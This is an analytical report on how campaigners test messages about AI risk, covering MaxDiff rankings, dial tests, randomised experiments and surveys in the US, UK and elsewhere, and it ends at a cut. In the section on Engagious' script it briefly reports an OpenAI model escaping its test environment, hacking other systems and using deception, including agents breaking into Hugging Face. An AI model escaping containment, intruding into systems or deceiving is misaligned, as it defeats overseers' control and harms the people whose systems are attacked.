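Most Americans already think AI is moving too fast, but few put it near the top of their concerns, so campaigners use message tests to look for messages that would make people care more or take action. These tests measure how people react to different wordings or arguments on one issue. In an October 2025 test, jobs and children came first and human extinction came last, and some campaigners now advise others not to open with extinction. Whether that is good advice depends on what the test measured.

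### Four ways to test a message

The simplest way to test a message is to show it to people and ask how much they agree with it or how convincing it is. A high rating may only mean that people already believed the message. In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, participants estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe, read one of several arguments that AI is risky, rated it from 1 to 5, and then gave a new estimate. In the first round, people were much more likely to lower their estimate than to raise it, often while calling the argument fairly compelling. The researchers attribute this to the counterarguments printed under each argument, because estimates rose overall in two later rounds without them.

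A forced choice makes people pick between messages, so they can't agree with all of them. This produces a clear ranking, but the winner may only be the best of a weak set. In a dial test, participants turn a dial to rate a speech or script moment by moment, as conservatives and liberals did in Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). This can show which sentence makes ratings drop, but people can enjoy a sentence without changing their minds.

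Only a randomised message experiment measures persuasion directly. Researchers randomly assign people to messages and compare their later views with those of a control group. Since the groups should otherwise differ only by chance, a large enough difference must come from the message.

Suppose 500 people read a message, another 500 read nothing, and support for a pause is near 50 percent in both groups. The standard error of the difference between the groups is √(0.5 × 0.5/500 + 0.5 × 0.5/500), or about 3.2 percentage points. If the message does nothing, the difference will fall within 1.96 standard errors, or about 6 points, 95 percent of the time. So if support is 54 percent among readers and 50 percent among the others, the message may have had no effect. Halving that margin to 3 points takes four times as many people. With 500 people in each group, a message that really adds 6 points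 will produce a statistically significant difference only about half the time, and a campaigner who tests 20 useless messages should expect one to produce a significant difference by chance.

Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach* randomly assigned 100 people to read one of four short texts about AI risk, and 79 percent said that reading it had made them more concerned. Because everyone read a warning, there was no control group to show whether the warnings themselves raised concern. Participants also had to judge how much their own views had changed, and they could choose from three degrees of "more concerned" but only one option for "less concerned". A story about gradually losing control of AI scored highest, but the differences between the texts were small enough that they could be due to chance. With 25 people per text, two texts would have to differ by about 28 percentage points on a yes-or-no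 question for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

### Jobs and children first, extinction last

In the October 2025 test, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) gave 1,063 Americans a forced-choice survey online over two days. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the communications agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. They believe that AI could cause human extinction and that politicians won't act without public pressure, so they had no obvious reason to want the extinction messages to fail.

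They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Within a theme, the messages used different tactics, such as stating a risk, appealing to consensus or telling a story. Each participant answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly chosen messages. Participants picked the message that would make them most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting their representative, and the one that would make them least likely to. Each message appeared about 3,500 times across the sample, enough to rank the messages.

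This technique is known as maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. In its simplest form, a message that people pick as best in 40 percent of its appearances and as worst in 15 percent scores 25, the difference between the two. Every question produces one best and one worst, so the scores of all 18 messages average about zero. Some messages must therefore score below zero even if all 18 would persuade people to visit their representative's office, and a message could come first even if hardly anyone would act on it.

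Messages about jobs had the highest average score, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons did moderately well. People more often picked the messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as worst, and existential risk scored lowest. It was worst or second worst in most groups but fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24, although the paper's abstract says it did worst "across all demographics".

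Trippenbach and colleagues think messages about jobs did well because high living costs made the threat feel personal. Children's safety matters to both parties, and people in focus groups kept mentioning two teenagers, Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, who killed themselves after talking to chatbots. Google searches for "AI suicide" and "AI regulation" rose together when Raine's death made the news in August 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" had stayed very low even after the 2023 letter calling for a pause.

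Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction fail. Reminders of death make people defensive, most people underestimate exponential growth, and people engage more with dangers they can relate to their own lives. They acknowledge that they inferred these reasons from research on other subjects. One counterexample is *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that did affect public opinion. They argue that it did so because many viewers remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. If so, people might take the risk of an AI catastrophe more seriously after seeing a smaller one.

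The scores show which messages people *expect* would move them, and people are often poor judges of that. They don't quite measure agreement, and they don't measure persuasion, because nobody compared people's views before and after reading, or with those of a control group. Focus group participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their own job with politics, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain. This casts doubt on the result that the jobs theme came first in a test of what would make people act.

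Three messages are also a small sample for a whole theme. One mental health message, which began "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real", did so badly that the theme's average would have risen to about zero without it. Trippenbach and colleagues found that the theme mattered more than the tactic, so clumsy writing is less likely to be why existential risk came last. But other writers might have produced three better messages about it.

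### The two "receptive" groups

Trippenbach and colleagues also recommend two groups for campaigners to approach first. They found these groups in a separate survey from June 2025, with about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents placed themselves on 15 scales, each between two opposite statements. The researchers combined overlapping answers into a smaller set of indices, so that a subject wouldn't count more because several questions covered it. A statistical model then assigned each person to the most probable of 20 groups. The two recommended groups are among the five that worried about AI or felt that their jobs were exposed to it, and were also more likely than average to take civic action.

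The "Tech-Positive Urbanites", an estimated 20.2 million people across the five countries, are educated, follow politics and protest more than most. They use AI a lot and are more willing than average to trust it with their finances. But they are twice as likely as the average respondent to say that AI could soon do almost everything in their job.

The "World Guardians", an estimated 31.2 million people, are wealthier, slightly older and more progressive, and they vote and sign petitions. They worry less about their own jobs but are almost twice as likely as others to fear that AI will make life harder for future generations. Sixty percent think AI is regulated too little, the highest share of any group.

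It makes sense for a campaign to start with worried people who already sign petitions. But the researchers chose these groups by their attitudes and habits, not their responses to the 18 messages, so calling them receptive to messages about jobs or children is a guess. That guess seems better for the Urbanites. A World Guardian who feels secure at work might respond more to a warning about AI in warfare, which 57 percent of the group worry about.

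### When researchers compare readers with non-readers

A randomised experiment from May 2024, funded by Georgia State University, tested whether news articles can change people's opinions of AI. About 3,000 Americans read a one-sentence definition of AI. Some then read a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's benefits, others read one on its risks, and a control group read neither. Everyone gave their opinions on scales from 1 to 7. The table shows how far each article moved the average compared with the control group.

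| Opinion | Benefits article | Risks article |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life | up 0.40 | down 0.80 |
| AI's benefits outweigh its risks | up 0.24 | down 0.67 |
| The federal government should regulate AI's development | no significant change | up 0.21 |
| Scientists should understand all the problems before releasing more AI | no significant change | up 0.31 |

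The warnings affected people more than the promises did. But the risks article changed what people expected from AI almost four times as much as it changed their support for regulation. Perhaps most readers already wanted regulation, or perhaps it is easier to make people pessimistic about a technology than to change which policies they support. The article covered lost jobs, surveillance, robots and schools, so the experiment can't show which of these had the effect.

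The groups are also hard to compare because the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, and the control group had no article to read. The control group ended up with 1,330 people, and the other two with 829 and 877. If the rule removed impatient people from only two groups, the articles may not explain all of the difference.

Much shorter messages seem to have less effect. In an experiment published in 2021, 55 percent of people who read a one-sentence warning of dangers, including the end of humanity, supported AI's development, compared with 58 percent of those who read no message.

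Researchers seldom check whether such effects last. The people in the 2024 experiment answered immediately after reading. Battiston and colleagues followed up after a couple of months and found no lasting effect. A single advertisement may therefore not change opinions for long, but campaigns can repeat their messages. Nobody seems to have tested the effect of hearing warnings about AI every week, along with replies to them.

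These experiments don't show whether extinction is a poor subject for a message, because none of them compared messages about extinction with messages about jobs or children. Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about extinction raised people's concern about catastrophe, so readers evidently don't simply ignore such warnings.

### "What happens next is a choice"

Campaigners answer the inevitability claim by saying that the future of AI is a choice, but hardly anyone has tested that message. The nearest thing to a test is an example advertisement in Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026). Blue Rose, a polling firm that tests messages for Democrats, combined the results of survey experiments on more than 1,000 online videos. It scored each video by how much it increased support for Democrats, and economic populism about AI scored higher than other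 topics. The example advertisement says that AI will eliminate 75 percent of jobs within five years, then adds, "What happens next is a choice."

The script lets viewers choose between letting corporations keep the profits and demanding a guaranteed job, health care and home, but it doesn't offer the option of slowing AI down. It assumes, much as company heads do, that job-destroying AI will arrive. Because the script also promises to protect incomes of up to $250,000, its success wouldn't show that the word "choice" persuaded anyone. To test that, researchers would have to show the script with and without the sentence containing that word, then ask viewers about a pause in AI development rather than about Democrats.

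*Polling as Propaganda* (2026), by the technology policy think tank ITIF, objects that the 75 percent figure has no credible basis and accuses Blue Rose of "optimizing disinformation". The objection matters to campaigners because a message that does well with a made-up number may do worse with a true one. ITIF also criticises a question that asked whether the government should prioritise helping workers who lose their jobs to AI, even if that limits technology companies' profits, or helping companies outcompete the rest of the world, even if they profit "while eliminating jobs in the US". Respondents favoured helping workers by 58 percent to 20 percent. ITIF is right that few people would choose the second option as worded, so this result is poor evidence that the race frame is weak.

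### Safety messages against race messages

*The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,200 Americans that tested messages real advocates use. Toscano and Stone showed people quotations in random order without naming the speakers. They did the survey for the Institute for Family Studies, which opposes attempts to stop states from regulating AI.

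| Speaker | Message | Agree |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | People who build AI must cultivate moral discernment | 60 percent |
| Senator Josh Hawley | AI works against the working man and installs a rich elite | 44 percent |
| Sam Altman | AI will speed up science and greatly improve life | 38 percent |
| David Sacks, White House AI adviser | America must help its companies win and cut red tape | 35 percent |
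| Marc Andreessen | Developing AI is a moral obligation | 32 percent |

Only 21 percent disagreed with Sacks's race message, and many people took no side. The Pope's statement did best, but it contains no call to slow down, and most company heads could sign it. These ratings suggest that people prefer a moral tone to a triumphant one, but they don't show that an argument for slowing AI would do better than an argument for racing.

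Forced-choice questions come closer to that comparison. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 69 percent of likely voters preferred a focus on safety review and 19 percent a focus on AI's opportunities. But answers depend heavily on how the options are described. In the institute's 2024 question, large majorities chose caution over speed, but according to TIME, the careful option meant preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States. Caution therefore came with a security benefit, which is usually the race frame's strongest argument.

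*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a conjoint experiment in seven countries. In this kind of experiment, researchers randomly vary several features of a policy to see which ones make people choose it. Respondents favoured putting safety ahead of innovation, though the result for China was not statistically significant. This method gives better evidence of what people want than a single loaded question, but it doesn't test whether an argument can change what they want.

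RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concludes that Americans care strongly about keeping a competitive edge. Competing with China came last of AP-NORC's six goals, but people may want to stay ahead and still rank other goals higher. People who want to slow AI therefore have reason not to assume that the public is indifferent to China.

GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a 2019 survey experiment, randomly assigned Americans to read different arguments about an AI arms race with China. It concluded that anyone warning of such a race has to explain the trade-offs between policies. The experiment is worth repeating because it took place years before most people had used a chatbot.

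### Everyday harms or extinction?

Campaigners have to choose their messages before that experiment is done, and they disagree about what to say first. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* relies on Trippenbach and colleagues and on a British randomised trial; extinction came last in both. It argues that people act on harms that are specific, local and possible to fight. It compares PauseAI's march of about 300 people in February 2026 with a petition in a small Pennsylvania town that gathered more than 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre.

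The comparison is unfair to PauseAI, because signing a petition takes a minute and marching takes a day. The neighbours of a data centre can also win by persuading a local council, whereas PauseAI needs a treaty. Tens of thousands of people signed up with PauseAI in September 2026, when warnings of extinction were in the news. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described the warnings as reaching a mainstream audience that had already soured on AI over jobs, power bills and data centres. The 2025 ranking may therefore be out of date, though the warnings may also have persuaded only people who were already worried about everyday harms.

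It is unclear whether public concern about AI is falling. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports, citing the Seismic Foundation, that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67 to 36 percent in two years. Trippenbach and colleagues, citing a Seismic report among other polls, say concern has held steady at around 60 percent.

Campaigners can learn more from people's reasons for rejecting the extinction message than from its rank. In 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* analysed the comments of Americans who disagreed, just under a third of the sample. Of these, 36 percent said other problems mattered more, 23 percent said AI would not cause extinction, and 22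 percent said it was not yet a threat. One wrote, "It is inevitable whatever AI becomes."

These are mostly doubts about priority, plausibility and timing, whereas Trippenbach and colleagues emphasise the fear of death, which people might not recognise in themselves. Doubts can change with events. In 2023, one respondent was unworried because Siri couldn't reliably take down a text message, a reason that would seem strange now. Many objected to the comparison with nuclear war, so Rethink Priorities suggests that such comparisons may cause a backlash. Campaigners could easily give the same warning without the comparison.

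Campaigners can raise more than one subject. Engagious recommends moving from current harms to recent incidents and then to catastrophe. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* argues that people with other worries, especially about the concentration of wealth and power, often want similar policies, so voters can support a law that reduces the risk of extinction without fearing extinction themselves.

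That approach raises a question of honesty. *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, expresses respect for people who sincerely fear extinction but objects to groups that survey the public to find whichever messages turn people against AI. The objection has some force against a campaigner who fears only extinction but talks only about electricity bills. It is much weaker against Trippenbach and colleagues, who say openly they want to use everyday concerns to build support for wider rules and who treat those concerns as real.

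### Popular messages and the wrong policy

A voter who responds to a message about an everyday harm may also want a remedy that does nothing about extinction. When the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between allowing local data centres with no AI-specific rules and banning them, 57 percent chose the ban and 21 percent chose the data centres. When the data centres came with safety rules and job protections, support for the ban fell to 38 percent, and 47 percent chose the regulated data centres. A campaigner who saw only the first result might campaign for a ban that many of its supporters would have traded for regulation.

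Campaigners for a pause face the same difficulty. The institute also tested a temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's, to last until research proved such systems safe. Respondents preferred the ban to no regulation by 63 to 17 percent, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66 to 21 percent. A message that makes people more worried about AI could therefore increase support for standards without changing support for a pause. That result would please the institute, which favours standards, but not PauseAI.

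Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about chatbots and suicide will lead to compulsory testing, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, which regulators could later use against catastrophic risks. They concede that politicians might instead stop at age limits for chatbots. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* offers a British precedent. After 14-year-old Molly Russell died, her father campaigned against Instagram's algorithm, and Parliament eventually passed the Online Safety Act, which covers far more than the harm that started the campaign. But that law regulates services people already use, whereas a pause would stop companies from training models that haven't hurt anyone yet. It is less obvious how a campaign about a child's death would lead to a pause.

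Personal stories can also distract people from policy. *The As-If Machine* (2026) tested an AI tool that turns a distant policy risk into a story about the user's own life. In a study about science funding, 13 percent of the responses describing how the tool failed said that people had focused on a personal predicament instead of the policy. A story about one worker who lost her job to AI could similarly leave readers thinking that she should retrain, just as people in the focus groups thought they should.

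Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, goes further and argues against building a popular movement at all. He expects other groups to capture it and promote "untractable or misguided proposals" (quoted in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*). The Transformer article points out that little unites striking Hollywood writers, neighbours of a data centre and researchers who write about superintelligence. One reader objected that a small group in San Francisco has no right to decide who hears about the greatest risk to their families. Leicht replied that he doesn't mind the public getting involved but objects to strategists organising that involvement.

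The reader makes the stronger moral argument, but Leicht's practical worry remains, as the message that came first in the 2025 test shows. People who fear for their jobs might support a pause, but they might be just as happy with Blue Rose's guarantee of a new job and protected income. Companies could accept that guarantee and still develop AI as fast as before.

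## How do reactions differ between groups and countries?

A campaign for a national law, let alone a treaty, has to persuade people who disagree about most other things. A national average doesn't show whether a message can do that, because the message may win over one group and put off another.

### One script for conservatives and liberals

In the summer of 2026, the research firm Engagious tried to write a warning about AI that would work on both American conservatives and liberals. It ran focus groups with dial tests on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. By August it had a four-part script.

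| Part | What participants heard about |
|---|---|
| Current problems | Jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation, privacy |
| Emerging problems | An OpenAI model that escaped its test environment, hacked others and used deception |
| Future problems | People using AI to cause a catastrophe or control others, and AI that threatens humans by itself |
| Government action | Federal testing, incident reports, a "kill switch", tighter chip export controls, state safety laws if Congress does nothing, more local say over data centres |

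The July version used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to make catastrophe seem plausible. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of OpenAI's agents breaking into the AI platform Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the change had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that people stopped dismissing the future problems as fearmongering.

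Engagious didn't test why conservatives were unmoved by the company heads. People may distrust a man who warns about his own product. *AI's PR is in the toilet for good reason*, in the conservative outlet The Blaze, compares the situation to Russian roulette in which "the people loading the cylinder are asking to be trusted", though liberals could have made the same objection. Party loyalty doesn't easily explain the difference either, since Musk had campaigned for Trump. Perhaps liberals defer more readily to people with technical authority. An incident is easier to accept than a warning because listeners have to believe only that it happened, not that somebody's forecast is right.

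The incident may not explain the whole effect, because Engagious changed other things too. It dropped the claim that AI makes people "dumber", which AI users didn't think applied to them, and said instead that AI is dehumanising. It also admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, which prompted people to mention *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

Engagious gives no scores or sample sizes, and small groups can't support precise comparisons. Suppose ten conservatives heard each version, and four found the first convincing while seven found the second convincing. Even if the versions were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about a quarter of the time. People in a focus group also influence one another, and nobody checked whether these participants still felt the same a month later. Such groups are good at exposing arguments that people find silly,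 so that the writer can fix them before a larger test.

In July, participants supported the six policies whether or not they feared a catastrophe. Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly and preferred specific rules to "more regulation" because they distrusted bureaucracy. Liberals liked the specific rules too, but some expected companies to flout them or the government to enforce them badly. "Who's regulating the regulators?" one woman asked. None of the six policies was a pause, so it is unknown whether the same script would persuade conservatives to support one.

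Conservatives also worried more than liberals that China would get hold of chips and use them against the United States. Some of the men feared that nothing would restrain China if America regulated itself. Most of these men supported a binding international agreement, which campaigners for a pause also propose in answer to this objection.

In an August survey by Just Capital (2026), 54 percent of people who opposed a pause said more competition from Chinese AI would be a major problem if development paused, and 55 percent said the same of losing technological or military dominance. Among the public as a whole, the figures were 33 and 40 percent. A treaty that bound China might therefore reassure many opponents, but nearly half didn't see Chinese competition as a major problem. Daily users of AI were the strongest supporters of a pause, although they were more likely than the general public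 to see major problems with one. So at least some supporters of a pause have thought about its possible drawbacks.

Engagious also tested a "techno-optimistic" script, which did badly. Participants doubted its promises about health, food and the economy, and didn't accept that AI would be an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. A script written by a company's advertising agency might have done better.

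### Six trade-offs and five messages in Britain

*The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026) could compare groups with more confidence because its sample was much larger. In late 2025, YouGov surveyed 2,911 UK adults for the project, of whom 2,774 counted in the weighted analysis. The sample included an extra 250 Black adults, 250 Asian adults and 400 voters in battleground constituencies, where the winning margin in 2024 was under three percentage points. Daniel Stone, whose study of metaphors found that industry describes AI as a race while campaigners use the language of war, now runs the research organisation Diffusion. Philanthropists paid for the survey project and, according to Stone, had no say in its findings.

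Respondents chose between two defensible positions on each of six issues.

| Protective position | Support | Opposing position | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government can investigate, audit and halt risky AI | 78 percent | Trust companies to manage safety | 10 percent |
| AI companies need creators' permission and must pay them | 70 percent | Companies need lawful access to compete | 17 percent |
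| Relying on American technology makes Britain too dependent | 69 percent | American tools keep Britain competitive | 15 percent |
| Restrict children's use of AI more tightly | 67 percent | Let children prepare for a digital world | 23 percent |
| No national digital identity | 51 percent | Make it easier to prove identity online | 35 percent |
| Keep health records from private companies | 48 percent | Share anonymised records for research | 41 percent |

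Making people choose reduces their tendency to agree with whatever statement they are given, but the exact margins are uncertain. Stone also reports asking these questions twice, the second time after telling people how favourably the public views AI companies. The protective side led on oversight by 57 points and then 62, compared with 68 when calculated from the table. On health records it led by 13 points and then 17, compared with 7 from the table. The direction of opinion is much clearer, since the protective side led on every issue in each version.

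The extra samples showed that enthusiasm for AI doesn't always go with distrust of government. Thirty percent of ethnic minority respondents were excited about AI, compared with 17 percent of white British respondents, and they were also about twice as likely to trust the government to control it (31 percent against 16). Most people in both groups still supported strong regulation (79 percent of ethnic minority respondents and 86 percent of white British respondents). A campaign that sounded hostile to AI could therefore lose people who would vote for regulation. But these are raw percentages, and young people and Londoners are also more excited than average, so age and location may explain part of the gap.

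Voters in battleground seats were 11 points more protective than other voters on children's use of AI and eight points more protective on dependence on America. They were also three points more protective on regulation, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

Stone then had respondents listen to five messages while moving a 0-to-100 slider that started at 50, and rate each message again afterwards. Diffusion's *UK Compass*, the online edition of the study, gives these averages.

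| Message | Slider after ten seconds | Rating afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Companies must pay creators for their work | 61.8 | 75.4 |
| An independent regulator that can switch off unsafe systems | 61.4 | 72.7 |
| Workers and unions get a say over AI | 61.9 | 72.2 |
| Keep AI under human control and prevent runaway risks | 53.9 | above 67.1 |
| Make Britain a leader in trusted AI | 62.5 | 67.1 |

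The message about runaway risks started and finished lowest on the slider, ending at 66.1. In a focus group in April 2026, one woman called such warnings "scaremongering" and another said that people could just pull the plug. This fits the American ranking by Trippenbach and colleagues, in which extinction came last. But after listeners had time to think, they rated the warning above the industry-friendly message, which had started highest. Campaigners should probably talk about something else when they have only a few seconds of someone's attention, but they might not need to when they have several minutes.

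Stone concludes that messages work when they say who is responsible, what the harm is and how to remedy it. That is plausible, but the five messages covered different subjects, so comparing them can't isolate the cause. People may care more about musicians' pay than about the distant future. The method was also slightly odd because listeners had to move the slider at least once every two seconds, even when they had no reaction.

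People who agree on a policy can still disagree about the slogan, as reactions to the message about workers show. It opened with a patriotic appeal to British workers, which many people in the professional focus groups disliked. Farah, who works on digital inclusion for Birmingham council, said "it's not a message that's been written for us. It's written about us." Flora, an employment lawyer, said "Keep the substance. Lose the flag," and suggested talking about people in call centres, hospitals, warehouses and classrooms instead.

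Fatalism also varied within the focus groups. Diffusion found that 13 of the 48 participants thought institutions could still act on AI, nine didn't and 26 wavered. Stone then traced how people moved from a concrete subject to what they felt was at stake. Conversations that began with "AI" or "robots" tended to end in dread and a loss of control, while those that began with the rich and powerful tended to end in a demand for action. He therefore advises campaigners to say who is replacing workers, and never to say that AI is taking their jobs.

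The evidence for this advice is weaker than it looks, because Stone judged both the participants' attitudes and their chains of reasoning from the same transcripts. Feeling powerless may lead people to talk about robots, in which case changing the subject wouldn't give them hope.

### Who should deliver the warning?

Stone's survey also covered people's views of institutions and public figures. The scores below are the percentage with a favourable view minus the percentage with an unfavourable one.

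| Possible messenger | Net score |
|---|---|
| Independent regulators | +26 |
| The police | +19 |
| Trade unions | +15 |
| Civil liberties groups | +15 |
| AI companies | −24 |
| American AI companies | −33 |
| Elon Musk | −53 |

These averages hide large differences between groups. Unions scored +45 among well-educated, worried people who use AI a lot, but −10 among mostly older people who seldom use it. Forty-four percent of Reform voters approved of Musk, compared with 3 percent of Greens. None of the focus group participants could name an individual they trusted on AI, and one of them, Flora, said there was "nobody I'd point my mum to."

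In the United States, the Future of Life Institute found that people looked to university researchers, international bodies, non-profit researchers and independent technology journalists for guidance on AI safety. One in five trusted nobody. The institute is a non-profit, so this result suits it, but the finding is believable. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that Republicans and Democrats differ over whether scientists keep the public's interests in mind, so a scientist may not reassure both equally.

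The evidence on clergy comes mostly from the Pope's statement, which did best in the survey by Toscano and Lyman Stone. But respondents didn't know that the Pope had said it, so the result can't show whether they would like it more or less from a priest. A harsher moral message might do worse, since the University of Wisconsin–Madison found that 49.5 percent of Americans disagreed that creating AI would be wrong whatever its benefits.

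In Diffusion's survey, parents of children under 18 were no more worried than other adults about AI's threat to children (38 percent against 41), although they seem natural messengers on chatbots and children. This may be because they had seen their own children use AI productively. Toscano and Stone found that 38 percent of American parents who were registered to vote worried about what AI would do to their children's job prospects, while about half worried about health and about crime. A bereaved parent may still be very persuasive, but as much because of what happened as because they are a parent.

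Former employees know the companies from the inside and have given up a salary to speak, which should make them credible, but nobody seems to have measured whether it does. People can like a messenger without being persuaded. A police officer, for example, would change few people's minds about superintelligence. A randomised experiment could test which messengers persuade people by attributing the same warning to a bishop, a union leader, a scientist, a former employee or a chief executive.

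### Advice for communities that polls often miss

Ordinary survey samples include too few people from small or hard-to-reach groups for researchers to learn much about them. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) surveyed 3,513 UK residents about eight uses of AI in November 2024, and deliberately recruited more people with low incomes, low digital skills, or Black or Asian backgrounds. This is a good way to learn what people in these groups think, but it doesn't show which messages would persuade them.

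Reactions also vary with place and education. Diffusion found that 14 percent of people in rural areas were excited about AI, compared with 30 percent in large cities. In the United States, Toscano and Stone found that voters with degrees were much less worried than other voters about losing their jobs to AI within two years. But tests of particular messages with Latino, disabled, religious or rural audiences are hard to find.

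The MacArthur Foundation's guide *Affirmative Futures* came out of discussions with leaders in technology and racial justice, including Joy Buolamwini, Timnit Gebru, Safiya Noble and Tawana Petty. It argues that billionaires are selling a bleak, predetermined future and that "this future is not inevitable."

The guide recommends building a message in four steps, starting with what people want. On police surveillance, for example, an advocate would first affirm that people want to be safe and free to speak. The advocate would then explain that people can't build safe communities if only governments and technology companies decide what to build, and describe what might happen if everyone had a say. The last step is a call to action, which each group fills in for itself. Other examples concern exam-monitoring software that has wrongly accused Black and brown students and students with disabilities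 of cheating.

The guide also lists phrases to avoid, including "If we don't own the future, China will" and "Tech has the power to save or doom us all." According to the guide, the second is a problem because both salvation and doom make technology seem inevitable, when people actually plan it to enrich a few. Campaigners who warn of extinction would presumably disagree with that reasoning.

The foundation explains "why this works" for each value it recommends, but it reports no test, only that the authors "have observed" these values gaining traction. Ibison, in *AI and the power of narratives*, gives similarly untested advice for the Joseph Rowntree Foundation, a British anti-poverty charity. She draws on four essays, one of which warns that debates about AI overlook the millions of people without basic digital skills. She wants civil society groups to teach people about AI and to tell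 stories that include those it already affects.

| Advice | Source | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Use a real incident, not company heads' warnings | Engagious | Two rounds of focus groups, with several changes at once |
| Name who is responsible, the harm and the remedy | Stone | Ratings of five messages, with no control group |
| In Britain, mention dependence on America before rivalry with China | Diffusion | A randomised test of question wording |
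| Start with what people want, and don't repeat opponents' phrases | MacArthur Foundation | No test reported |
| Teach people about AI and include those left offline | Ibison | No test reported |

Untested advice can still be good, because people who have organised in a neighbourhood for years may know things about it that a national panel would not reveal. The advice would also be easy to test by showing some residents the guide's message on surveillance and others an ordinary one.

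### Optimism and worry around the world

Americans are unusually pessimistic about AI, so results from the United States are a poor guide to the rest of the world. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) brings together several international surveys. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries in spring 2025. On average, 59 percent said AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, and 52 percent said they made them nervous. A separate survey by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG covered 48,340 people in 47 countries.

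| Place | What people reported |
|---|---|
| China | Among the most excited; 78 percent expected AI to save them time, against 56 percent worldwide |
| India | Nervousness rose by 14 points in a year, the most anywhere, while excitement rose by two |
| South-East Asia | Over 80 percent in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore expected AI to change their lives profoundly |
| Nigeria | Over 60 percent expected AI to create more jobs than it eliminates |
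| Mexico | Over 60 percent also expected more jobs |
| Europe | Less excited and more nervous than most, though since 2022 more Germans and French people have come to see net benefits |
| United States | 67 percent expected AI to eliminate jobs; 31 percent trusted their government to regulate it, the lowest share anywhere |

Some of these differences may come from who answered. In Nigeria, the Melbourne survey reached mostly educated city dwellers, although it reports that the gaps between countries remain after adjusting for age and education. Results from Nigeria also can't represent all of Africa, nor can results from Mexico represent all of Latin America. People in some cultures agree more readily with survey statements, which would inflate both reported excitement and reported nervousness.

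People can be optimistic about AI without being eager for more of it. They may feel more at ease with a technology if they trust whoever oversees it, and in Singapore 81 percent of respondents trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. An Indonesian and an American could want equally strict rules, but the American might be the only one who doubts they will be introduced.

### Whose race is it?

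People who talk about an AI race tend to assume that their listeners live in one of the competing countries, but most people in the world don't. In a rare test of this language outside those countries, Diffusion asked its British sample how important it was for the UK to develop its own AI capabilities. A random third saw only that question, another third saw it with "rather than relying on technologies from the United States" added, and the rest saw it with "before China does" added.

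| Wording | Extremely or very important | Not very important at all |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 53 percent | 7 percent |
| Rather than relying on the United States | 63 percent | 5 percent |
| Before China does | 55 percent | 10 percent |

Mentioning America made people care more, but mentioning China hardly changed the total share who cared. Yet the China wording raised the share who said "extremely important" from 25 to 32 percent, so it seems to have made some people care more and others less. It raised the total share by 20 points among people who had voted for Reform. The total fell by eight points among Green voters, but only about 55 of them saw each version, so that drop may be chance.

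Few Britons seem to think of AI as a race. When Diffusion asked people to explain AI to a friend, they compared it to brains and machines and almost never to a race. In a small collection of speeches and documents by politicians, executives and other elites, about 6 percent of the metaphors were about racing.

Many people abroad see neither of the main competitors as a safe winner. In Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries, which Stanford HAI also reports, a median of 37 percent trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 27 percent for China and 53 percent for the European Union. Americans who hear that "we" must beat China can see the race as theirs to win, but for Kenyans or Brazilians it is about which foreign country will supply their AI.

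Replies to the race frame also change meaning between countries. The British question concerned building more AI at home, so a campaigner who stirs up resentment of American dominance in order to slow AI down could end up with another competitor. A pause might also look different from a country with no leading AI company. The country would have no lead to lose, but its people might suspect rich countries of keeping the best systems for themselves, as China already seems to suspect the Americans of doing.

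None of these international surveys asked whether people think AI can be stopped. In Malaysia or Indonesia, where people are more excited than nervous, "AI is coming whatever we do" may well sound like good news. Governments there can do little alone to stop companies in California or Hangzhou from training more powerful models, but they can decide whether schools, hospitals and police forces use those models. For much of the world, the most practical part of the debate is therefore forced adoption.

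## Why did the case for slowing AI gain ground in 2026?

In 2023 more than 31,000 people asked AI companies to pause, but the companies carried on. By September 2026 the heads of several leading companies were calling for slower development. Incidents, warnings from insiders, anger about data centres and years of campaigning could all have played a part, and the order of events gives some idea of how much each contributed.

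| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
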